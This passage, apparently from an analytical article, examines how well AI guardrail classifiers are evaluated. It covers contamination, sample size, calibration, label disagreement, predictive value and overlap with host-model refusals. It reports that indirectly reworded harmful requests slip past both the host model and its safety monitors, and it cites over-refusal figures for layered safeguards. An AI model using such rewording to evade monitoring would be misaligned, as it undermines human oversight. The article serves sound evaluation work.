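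The correction has gaps. The checks cannot show whether the rewriting removed the traces or only weakened them. The harmful answers are all synthetic, so there was no human text to compare them with. A Claude model also helped select the synthetic requests, which may have favoured the two Claude models in the test. They did 12 and 20 points better on those requests than on the rest, the largest differences of any system. A tester should therefore ask which models wrote and selected the items, as well as whether the tool was previously exposed to them.

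*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) found much larger differences when it tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. That fall of 57.2 percentage points, the study's best-known figure, is a relative drop of about 63%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, but it started much lower, at 56.2%.

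Some of these gaps are misleading, because the score combines harmful and harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A model that rarely flags anything will do worse on the new prompts even if it recognises harm equally well in both groups. Llama Guard 3 8B is a good example. Its score fell by 26 points, but the study's totals imply that it detected about 22% of the harmful public prompts and somewhere between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Its gap comes almost entirely from the mix. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives about 90% and between 29% and 36%, so its fall is real. (These are rough figures, since the study's breakdown by source adds up to 100 more prompts than its stated total.)

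Young suspects that the models had trained on the public datasets, but acknowledges that the results don't prove it. The new prompts were also harder, because they put the request in a plausible professional setting, whereas many public prompts are openly harmful. There were only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points, and each model was tested on each prompt only once.

BELLS-O can help separate the two explanations because it includes both public and newly handwritten prompts, all of them clearly harmful. All 24 systems with scores on harmful requests did better on the public prompts than on the handwritten ones, although the gap was tiny for one system. This fits with contamination, though the two groups of prompts also differ somewhat in subject. But Qwen3Guard 8B, which fell by 57 points in Young's study, detected 97.9% of the public prompts and 91.0% of the handwritten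 ones, a gap of only seven points. It seems to handle new prompts well when the harm is obvious and to fail mostly when it is not. It would help if testers reported results for clear and subtle items separately and kept both out of public datasets.

### How many items are enough?

Repeating a test is worthwhile, but many tools score nearly the same each time. Waibl and colleagues ran nearly all their tests of harmful requests and answers five times, and the standard deviation of each system's accuracy was at most 0.74 points. They ran the jailbreak tests only once and assumed those results were similarly stable. The number of test items limits precision far more than variation between runs does.

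Several tools in BELLS-O raised no false alarms on the 300 harmless requests, but that is too few requests to support an advertised false-alarm rate of zero. If a tool's true rate were 1%, each harmless request would have a 99% chance of passing, and the chance that 300 independent requests all pass would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates would make a perfect result even less likely, so 1% is roughly the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level.

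Under the statistical rule of three, an event that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Waibl and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula that puts the limit at 1.3%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. To support a claim of at most 100 per million, a vendor would need to test about 30,000 harmless messages with no alarms. Even then, the claim would hold only for messages like those in the test. The share of a deployer's alarms that are false also depends on how common harmful messages are.

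The rule assumes that the test items are independent, but often they are not. The second jailbreak set in BELLS-O contains 8,233 harmful prompts, all versions of ten requests. A tool that misses one version of a request will probably miss others. BELLS-O estimates that the whole set is about as informative as 155 unrelated prompts, and widens its intervals accordingly. A vendor that multiplies its test items by rewording them should do the same.

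Guardrail tools sometimes give no verdict, and a detection rate that leaves out those cases can make a tool look more dependable than it is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no readable verdict on 19.7% of the requests in BELLS-O, mostly because it refused to respond to them. Waibl and colleagues exclude these requests from its detection rate but report how many there were. Young found that two guardrail models, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, answered the message instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively, and sometimes wrote the harmful material they should have blocked. These percentages are approximate because Young identified the cases by an automatic search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand.

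### Confidence and speed

Many tools give a confidence score as well as a verdict. A tool is well calibrated if its verdicts are correct about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Calibration matters to a deployer that wants to block only the most certain cases and send the doubtful ones to a person.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured calibration on about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, half of them harmful. Hu sorted the verdicts into ten groups by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the differences. The table shows results for four guardrail tools on six of the datasets. Hu left out the seventh, on everyday morality, because the tools were not made for it.

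| System | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5 points |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8 points |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6 points |
| Six general models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5 points |

The study's most striking figures, a false-alarm rate of 85% and a miss rate of 54%, come from two general models, not guardrail tools. All four tools had fewer false alarms and better calibration than the average general model. ShieldGemma still missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis look best overall, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the six datasets, so their figures may somewhat overstate their performance.

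Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix. Hu rescaled each general model's confidence with a single number chosen on half of the items, and the calibration error on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Rescaling changes no verdicts, so a model that misses half of all harmful items will still miss them. A vendor would also have to repeat the adjustment for customers whose traffic has a different share of harmful messages. Outsiders cannot check the calibration of Microsoft's and Amazon's tools because, according to Kang and colleagues, those tools do not reveal confidence values.

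Speed is simpler to measure, but it can vary widely between datasets. PIGuard averaged 0.21 seconds per prompt in BELLS-O, with about 0.03 seconds on five of the six datasets and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long prompts. A deployer that checks long documents would care mainly about the slower figure. The measured time also depends on where the tool runs. Waibl and colleagues timed all remote services from a single server in the United States, while their times for tools on their own machines include no network delay. A vendor should therefore state the message length, hardware and location along with the time.

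## Do its alarms mean anything where it is used?

A tool can detect exactly what its specification describes and still raise alarms that have little to do with harm. It is valid in use only if its categories correspond to harm and its accuracy holds for the people, languages and subjects the vendor names.

### Does the category correspond to harm?

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrail tools on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2% of the annotations as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's alarms fell under "Specialized Advice", its category for financial, medical or legal advice.

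Giving advice is part of a counsellor's job, so most of these alarms probably flagged routine counselling. The tool worked in the narrow sense that it detected advice, but a valid association between advice and harm is missing in this setting. The same category might make sense for a general chatbot, which could harm someone by telling them to stop taking a medicine.

The flag rates don't show which tool is best, since 2% could also be far too low. Kim and colleagues therefore checked how many toxic or inappropriate therapist responses each tool caught. Llama Guard caught 34%, OpenAI's tool 9% and ShieldGemma 3%. The study also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless responses a tool lets through. Llama Guard's was 0.51, which implies it flagged about 33% of the harmless responses. That is nearly the same share as for the harmful ones, so a deployer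 would learn almost nothing from its alarms.

These detection rates are rough. They look like 12/35, 3/35 and 1/35, so the study may have included only about 35 harmful responses. The human labels also followed OpenAI's categories of harm, which puts the other two tools at a disadvantage.

A deployer can change Llama Guard's categories because the list is part of the prompt, as Meta's *Llama Guard 3* documentation shows. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) replaced that list with three labels developed with clinical psychologists: safe, risk of self-harm, and risk of harm to others. Under these definitions, "I'm drowning in work" is safe, and so is talk of past trauma without signs of current danger. Ten psychologists then played patients in chats with an AI therapist, and three others labelled each of the 1,134 patient messages.

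With the new categories and a threshold that caught 90% of the risky messages, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6.6% of the safe ones. The team's own tool, MindGuard, flagged 3.1%, but the team works for Sword Health, which makes it. The much smaller 1B version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 71%, so good categories help only if the tool can apply them. The results are less precise than they look, because only about 42 of the messages were risky. They are also not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who were looking for bad counselling rather than patients at risk.

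### Other subjects and other languages

*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrail tools can recognise harm in technical language. One of its prompts asks for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead investors or lenders. A tool that recognises only the everyday meaning of "haircut" would probably let the prompt through.

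The test has 2,275 prompts from finance, medicine and law. The table compares six tools' F1 scores on these prompts with their average F1 scores on six public test sets. F1 combines the detection rate and the predictive value into one number that is low if either is low.

| Tool | Public test sets | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 48.1 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
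| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.9 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| ExpGuard 7B | 85.7 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |

ShieldGemma would look reasonable to a bank that saw only the public scores, but it missed almost everything in finance. WildGuard did about as well on the specialist prompts as on the public ones. A deployer therefore can't predict a tool's performance in a particular field from its general scores. As in BELLS-O, Azure's low scores partly reflect categories it lacks, which here include fraud.

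ExpGuard is the team's own tool, and its lead is harder to interpret. When the team retrained it without the specialist examples, its overall score on the specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, barely above WildGuard's 84.4. Nearly all of its advantage therefore comes from training on those examples, which the team produced in much the same way as the test. ExpGuard may have learned something about finance, medicine and law, or it may have learned what prompts written by GPT-4o around Wikipedia terms tend to look like. Testing it on questions from real bank customers would help show which.

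The whole data collection is in English, but vendors often claim to support more languages. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page lists eight languages for content moderation, and NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* page lists nine, for a tool trained on synthetic data. A vendor with good results in English and none in Thai could claim that its tool accepts Thai text, but not that it detects harm in Thai.

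### Who decides what is harmful?

All of these scores depend on the reference standard. For most items, Choi and colleagues used labels from three AI models and kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category. Finance experts then checked the finance part of the test and agreed almost completely with the AI labels. But these experts were co-authors, and revising existing labels usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch. No doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal parts.

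Some of the labels are debatable. For example, a prompt about how to make a risk-free profit by betting on several platforms is labeled "harmful", even though such betting isn't always illegal, according to the accompanying explanation. Many gamblers would disagree with that label, though a bookmaker would probably accept it.

Better-qualified labellers don't necessarily settle such questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute training session, but they agreed poorly on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists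 disagreed more on suicide and self-harm than on most other subjects.

Much of the disagreement was over principle. On a scale for how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pretend to be therapy. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither holds. Three psychiatrists can't represent the whole profession, but they show that a label from "an expert" may depend on which expert the vendor hired.

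People and models may agree more easily on whether a crisis is present than on whether a reply is good. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three AI models disagreed on whether there was a crisis in only 6.8% of 3,000 items. But agreement seems to depend on the material. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), AI judges disagreed 70.8% of the time on whether a scenario called for a crisis response. Even when AI models agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

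Vendors can also make agreement look better than it is by reporting it as a simple percentage. Suppose that two people each mark 4% of messages as unsafe, entirely at random. They will still agree on about 92% of messages, because both call nearly everything safe. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 95% of messages, kappa would be only about 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Real studies show the same gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. The three psychologists who labelled the MindGuard messages were unanimous on 94.4% of them, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was only 0.57. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI model's verdicts matched those of experts 78% to 87% of the time, with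 a kappa between 0.33 and 0.39.

When experts disagree, a vendor can at least show how much the disagreement affects its results. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) is a good model. Two trainee clinical psychologists independently labelled 94 messages. They agreed fully on 41 and resolved nearly all the others by a rule fixed in advance. The team then recalculated every result using the second psychologist's labels. No conclusion changed direction, and the largest shift was 9.8 percentage points. A guardrail vendor could do the same and publish its detection rate as a range.

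When labellers disagree about values, adding more labellers won't resolve the disagreement, so the vendor has to choose a standard and state it. For example, the vendor could write in its intended-use statement that the tool flags messages that at least two of three licensed psychologists would pass to a crisis team. A deployer that prefers a stricter or looser standard would then know that the published figures don't apply to its case.

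### Why clear cases flatter a tool

Experts agree most easily on obvious cases, but a test that includes only those cases is also easier for the tool. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion spectrum bias. It often arises in case-control studies, which recruit sick and healthy people separately. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. The article cites a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overstated diagnostic performance about threefold, compared with designs that recruited everyone from one population.

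Researchers know about this problem and sometimes accept it because the condition they are studying is rare. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues say they had to use a case-control design to study hearing tests for children starting school, because so few of the children had a hearing loss. They also point out that such a design can't measure predictive value directly, because the researchers choose how many people with the condition to include.

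Most guardrail test sets are case-control studies in this sense. The tester gathers harmful messages from one source and harmless ones from another, and often removes the doubtful ones. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content, and Choi and colleagues discarded the 4.8% of generated specialist items on which the AI models could not agree. Both choices were sensible, since it is hard to score a tool on an item whose correct label nobody knows, but a deployer's users will still send borderline messages.

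A filter from the Canadian AI institute Mila, which detects AI answers that encourage or assist suicide, shows how much results can depend on the test examples. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* page reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples. On a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded examples, which are harder to detect, the filter caught about 89%. A buyer who saw only the first figure would expect it to catch nearly all of them.

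The best protection against spectrum bias is to draw the test items from real traffic, including dull and ambiguous ones. This is possible even in mental health, where *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations. But because harm is rare, it requires a lot of labeling. If one message in 200 is harmful, a tester has to label about 20,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones.

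### Verily's crisis filter

In October 2025, the health technology company Verily published an unusually detailed evaluation of a guardrail tool, *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025). The tool is a filter that reads users' messages for signs of a mental health crisis and sorts the crises into eight types, such as suicide, psychosis and abuse. Verily built the filter and ran and funded the study, and eight of the nine authors are employees who own shares in the company.

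The team had language models write 1,800 messages, half of them crisis messages. Two clinicians at Verily labelled the messages and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. The filter's sensitivity was 0.990 and its specificity 0.992, so it missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and raised 7 false alarms on the other 900.

The high kappa partly reflects how easy the messages were. About 91% of the crisis messages were explicit, such as "I want to kill myself". The harmless ones were routine health messages on subjects like appointments, insurance and diet. The set therefore gives little evidence of how the filter would treat someone who is grieving, or who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago. The team included spelling mistakes, emojis and slang such as "unalive", but only in English.

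Nelson and colleagues then tried the filter on 794 human-written messages related to mental health, from a public Nvidia dataset. Sensitivity barely changed, at 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859, meaning the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. The harmless messages in this set were probably much closer in subject to the crisis messages than those in the earlier test. Verily deserves credit for publishing this result, but even this test was not fully independent, because two authors, one of them a Verily employee, reviewed Nvidia's labels and changed 55 of them.

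The team also tested two general guardrail tools:

| Tool | Detection rate, Verily's messages | False-alarm rate, Verily's messages | Detection rate, Nvidia's messages | False-alarm rate, Nvidia's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| Nvidia's content safety tool | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

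Verily's filter had by far the best balance between catching crises and avoiding false alarms on Verily's own messages. On Nvidia's messages it still caught the most crises but also raised the most false alarms, although the differences in false alarms were not statistically significant. The comparison on Verily's messages is rather unfair to the other tools, because their makers did not design them for all eight types of crisis. OpenAI's tool, for example, caught 92% of the messages about violence towards others but only 10% of those about neglect. The comparison on Nvidia's messages may favour Nvidia's tool, because Nvidia used some of the messages to train it.

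### How many alarms are correct?

Half of the messages in both of Verily's tests were crises, which would not be true of any real service. To find out what an alarm would mean in practice, a deployer needs the base rate as well:

predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all messages that correctly trigger an alarm, and the bottom is the share that trigger any alarm. Suppose a service handles 100,000 messages, 500 of which are real crises (a base rate of 0.5%) and 99,500 of which are harmless.

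| | With the results on Verily's messages | With the results on Nvidia's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Crises flagged | 495 | 491 |
| Crises missed | 5 | 9 |
| False alarms | 796 | 14,030 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 38% | 3.4% |

The filter catches nearly the same number of crises in both columns, but more than one in three alarms would be a real crisis in the first column, compared with about one in 30 in the second. If each alarm took a minute to check, checking all the alarms in the second column would take about 240 hours. Nelson and colleagues publish the same predictive values in their supplement and conclude that the filter is best used for screening, with people checking its alarms.

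Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alarm raises the odds that a message is a crisis. It is about 124 on Verily's messages and 7 on Nvidia's. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) uses this ratio to decide when a change in accuracy matters. A test's sensitivity or specificity may differ between groups of patients, and the paper calls this bias when the likelihood ratio changes too, because the same result then means something different. By that standard, the results on Verily's own messages are a poor guide to accuracy on messages like Nvidia's.

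Even the 38% is uncertain, because the filter raised only seven false alarms on Verily's messages and chance could have changed that number a lot. The 95% interval for the predictive value runs from 20% to 57%.

The 0.5% base rate is a guess, and the true rate may well be lower on a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, about 6% of the filter's alarms would be correct with the first set of results and about 0.3% with the second. The comparison is loose because Verily's filter also flags other kinds of crisis and OpenAI warns that its estimate may change. A service for people in treatment might have a much higher rate. If 5% of its messages indicated a crisis, 87% of alarms would be correct with the first set of results and 27% with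 the second.

By the formula, if a tool catches nearly all harmful items, about half of its alarms are correct when its false-alarm rate equals the base rate. A deployer with a base rate of 0.05% would therefore need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% for half the alarms to be correct. To support a claim of that rate, by the rule of three, a vendor would have to test some 6,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm, compared with the 900 in Verily's first test.

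A high predictive value is not enough either. OpenAI's tool raised only one false alarm on Verily's messages. At a base rate of 0.5%, about 68% of its alarms would be correct, a far higher share than for Verily's filter, but it would miss 58% of the crises. *aipsy-judge* argues that false alarms are better than misses in a screening tool, because a person only has to take a second look. That argument is persuasive for 796 false alarms but less so for 14,030, because reviewers start to skim.

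Vendors can reduce false alarms with a second check, run only on messages the first one flags. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, added such a check to remove false alarms caused by metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events. On messages from the same Nvidia dataset, specificity rose from 0.900 to 0.984, while sensitivity fell from 0.888 to 0.877. At a base rate of 0.5%, the second check would raise the share of correct alarms from about 4% to 22%, but about five or six more crises would be missed per 100,000 messages.

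Once a tool is running, a deployer allowed to read the messages can measure predictive value directly by having people check a random sample of alarms. Missed crises are much harder to count. With the first set of Verily's results, only 5 of the 98,709 messages the filter lets through would be crises, so a reviewer could read several thousand of them and find none.

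## Does adding the tool reduce harm?

A correct alarm prevents harm only if something worse would have happened without it. The host model might have refused the request anyway. If the alarm goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer may ignore it. A blocked user may get the same answer from another chatbot. Blocking can also cause harm when someone who needs help gets a preset refusal.

### Requests the host model would refuse anyway

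In a made-up example, users send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests and the host model refuses 950 of them. The deployer then adds a guardrail tool that flags 900 of the 1,000.

| | Tool flags | Tool misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host model refuses | 880 | 70 | 950 |
| Host model answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90%. But 880 of the 900 alarms are for requests the host model would refuse anyway, so the tool reduces harmful answers only from 50 to 30, a cut of 40%. If the tool's errors were independent of the host model's, it would catch 90% of those 50, leaving 5.

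Real tools show this kind of overlap. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, all with the same aim. Given eight tries at each request, Google's Gemma-4-31B complied at least once with 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set four guardrail tools to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot messages and ran them on the same requests. The table shows the results for the indirect versions.

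| Tool | Flagged, all requests | Flagged, requests the model refused | Flagged, requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 63% | 55% |

The last column shows how much each tool would reduce the number of requests answered. Llama Guard 3 would reduce it by only 4%, although it flagged 94% of the blunt versions. A vendor that tested it on blunt requests would get an excellent score on requests that Gemma nearly always refuses.

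Karne graded the answers against the original requests to check whether an indirect request is simply a milder one that the model is right to answer. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, 297 produced at least one answer that two separate graders both considered harmful.

The overlap seems to arise because the host model and the tools both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, by the average difference between the activations for indirect requests and those for their blunt versions. With the text unchanged, the share of answered requests that the tool flagged rose from 26% to 100%. This was one experiment on one tool, and language models wrote the reworded requests, so real users' indirect requests may differ.

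A guardrail tool can prevent many more harmful answers when the host model rarely refuses. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used a small host model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts without the input filter and 17 with it. The filter missed 22 prompts. If its errors were independent of the host model's, the host would have answered about 16 of those, so the two sets of errors overlapped barely more than chance would predict. The 97% reduction is impressive, but it would be a poor forecast for a host model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests.

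Slingshot AI runs a separate self-harm classifier beside its mental health chatbot, Ash. *Beyond Simulations*, the company's audit of 20,000 live conversations, found 80 confirmed cases of suicide or self-harm risk that the classifier had missed. Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of them, which shows that the host model made up for most of the classifier's misses. Measuring what the classifier adds would require the opposite count, the cases that Ash missed and the classifier caught. Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six with such a risk. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, so the classifier could not have added anything on that measure, though six cases are very few.

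Adding a second tool may not help much if it resembles the first. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules and one AI judge together missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their errors were independent. Yang also extended the rules, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extension caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed. A buyer could therefore pay for a more accurate tool and get no extra protection.

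### When a person handles the alarm

Yang counted an action as caught in the joint miss rates if a check referred it to a human. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and five of the study's conclusions reversed when Yang counted referrals as misses instead. The right way to count depends on what the human reviewers do with referred actions, and the study has no data on that.

Reviewers can also run out of time. In the first half of the Ash audit, clinicians read 276 conversations that an AI judge had flagged but the classifier had not. Of these, 231 showed no sign of suicide or self-harm risk. The team raised the threshold for the second half because the clinicians could not keep up. A deployer whose staff face a similar queue might respond to few of a tool's alarms, even if the tool is excellent.

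### A result for a pairing

How much a guardrail reduces harm can depend on the host model. *SaplingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for teenagers that rewrites risky requests and gives the host model guidance on how to answer. Its developers tested it with nine host models on 276 scripted conversations. The share of harmful responses fell by 15.6 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B and by 8.4 with GPT-OSS. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), another guardrail raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 7.7 points and GPT-5.2 Pro's by 2.8. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the material a guardrail reads can also change its verdict, so a product that looks up documents may get different results from one that doesn't.

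A measured benefit therefore applies to a tool paired with a particular host model. Medicine has a similar pairing in the companion diagnostic, a test doctors need to use a particular drug safely and effectively. In 1998, the FDA approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin together with HercepTest, which identifies tumours with too much of the protein HER2. Even an accurate test helps patients only if the drug works in those it selects. A guardrail vendor could likewise name the host model and version in its claim. OpenAI does this for one of its own safeguards, which gives the model a summary of earlier safety concerns. The company reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% "on GPT-5.5 Instant".

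The comparison is imperfect because a companion diagnostic selects patients for a drug, while a guardrail tool checks everyone's messages. Herceptin also stays much the same for decades, whereas a deployer may replace its host model within months, and a new trial for every model would be expensive. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem and lets some cancer tests name a group of similar drugs on their labels. A vendor could similarly test its tool with several host models and claim that it works across a range of them. SaplingGuard cut harmful responses by 60% to 75% on all nine host models, which is fairly consistent. But without it, all nine gave harmful responses between 13% and 21% of the time, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform on a much safer model.

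### What blocking costs

Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests in the earlier example arrive among 100,000 messages, and the tool wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 harmless ones. It would block 990 harmless messages and prevent 20 harmful answers. Nearly half of the alarms would be correct, but only about 1% of all alarms would prevent a harmful answer. The tool would block about 50 harmless messages for each harmful answer it prevented. A vendor could report this ratio, which resembles medicine's "number needed to treat". Blocking 50 harmless messages may be acceptable if it prevents an answer with bomb instructions, but not if it prevents one with a swear word.

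Some of those blocked messages matter a great deal to their senders. In the Jev study, the input filter raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3 to 27 out of 250. One blocked prompt was "What is suicide?", which a student or a worried parent might ask. The test prompts were designed to resemble dangerous ones, so the rate in ordinary traffic would probably be lower. False refusals also accumulate as a deployer adds safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the strictest of seven safeguards refused 39% of a set of harmless prompts on its own, and all seven together refused 83%.

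The harm from a false alarm depends on what the user sees next. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge different ways of refusing, and partial help, meaning general information without usable details, came out best. A tool that can only return a preset refusal cannot offer this. Ash's classifier shows a banner with crisis resources while the conversation continues, so a false alarm does the user little harm.

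A buyer who counts only harmful responses can miss this difference and choose the less helpful version of a tool. When the SaplingGuard team replaced the rewriting step with fixed safety instructions, harmful responses fell from 5.3% to 4.5%. But the share of responses with the top rating, for rejecting the harmful idea and giving constructive guidance, fell from 22% to 13%.

### Ways to measure the benefit

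A deployer can start with a silent trial, in which the tool flags messages in live traffic but blocks nothing. Reviewers can then count how many flagged messages received a harmful answer. This measures how much the tool's flags overlap with the host model's own refusals in real use, without the tool wrongly blocking anyone. The trial can't show how users react to being blocked or whether reviewers respond to flags. The deployer also needs to decide in advance what to do if a flagged message reveals that someone is in danger.

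Before-and-after comparisons include those reactions, but they also include the effects of everything else that changed. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that responses falling short of its mental health guidelines had dropped by 65% to 80%. It had retrained the model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also cautions that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can greatly affect its figures.

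In a staged rollout, the deployer switches the tool on for one region or customer at a time, preferably in random order, and compares those that have it with those still waiting. This makes a change that affects everyone in the same week, such as a new host model, less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Everyone eventually gets the tool. But if there are only a few groups, ordinary differences between them can hide a modest benefit or suggest one that doesn't exist.

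Randomly assigning many users to have the tool or not gives the clearest answer, because the two groups should be alike on average except for the tool. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes live experiments on the tutor Khanmigo, most of which assign each conversation separately, so the same student may see both versions. This would be a mistake for a guardrail tool, since a blocked user could open a new conversation that might not have the tool and get the answer there. Assigning each user to one group avoids this problem, but the deployer still wouldn't see who went to another company's chatbot.

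### What live experiments have found

There seems to be no published randomised trial of a guardrail tool around a live chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a randomised trial, but it tested a whole mental health product, so it can't isolate the effect of a filter.

The closest evidence comes from video platforms. *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes a two-week randomized experiment on a filter for copied videos, using 10% of the platform's traffic. Views of copied videos fell by 2.5%, with no significant change in how long people stayed. Gabani cites a similar test on livestreams, in which views of unwanted streams fell by 6% to 8%. Both tests measure what viewers saw, which is closer to harm than a detection rate is.

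Other live tests use weaker measures. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports 41% more moderation actions and higher precision, but not whether users saw fewer harmful videos. In *VLM as Policy* (2025), user reports fell significantly on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. That is encouraging, but the system checked only videos that users had already reported more than five times, so user reports were used both to select the videos and to measure the result.

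Better detection may also reduce harm only slightly. In a simulation on moderation traffic, *UNIVID* (2026) found that a new system improved detection of previously missed violations by 11.8%, but the overall violation rate fell only from 1.38% to 1.34%.

These results don't apply directly to chatbots. An uploaded video has no host model that might have refused to make it, so the experiments don't measure the overlap between what the tool blocks and what a host model would refuse anyway. Companies may also have better evidence that they don't publish. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk-control system that ran for months in live use, but withholds its traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons.

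### Rare harms and unprotected groups

Some harms are too rare to measure in a trial. Suppose that one user in 100,000 suffers a severe harm each year and the tool halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 4.7 million users in each group for a year, with roughly 47 cases expected in the group without the tool and 24 in the group with it. A few very large chatbots have enough users, but their operators would still have to find out what happened to users after they closed the app. No trial could measure the tool's effect on a harm that might happen once in a decade, such as a mass poisoning.

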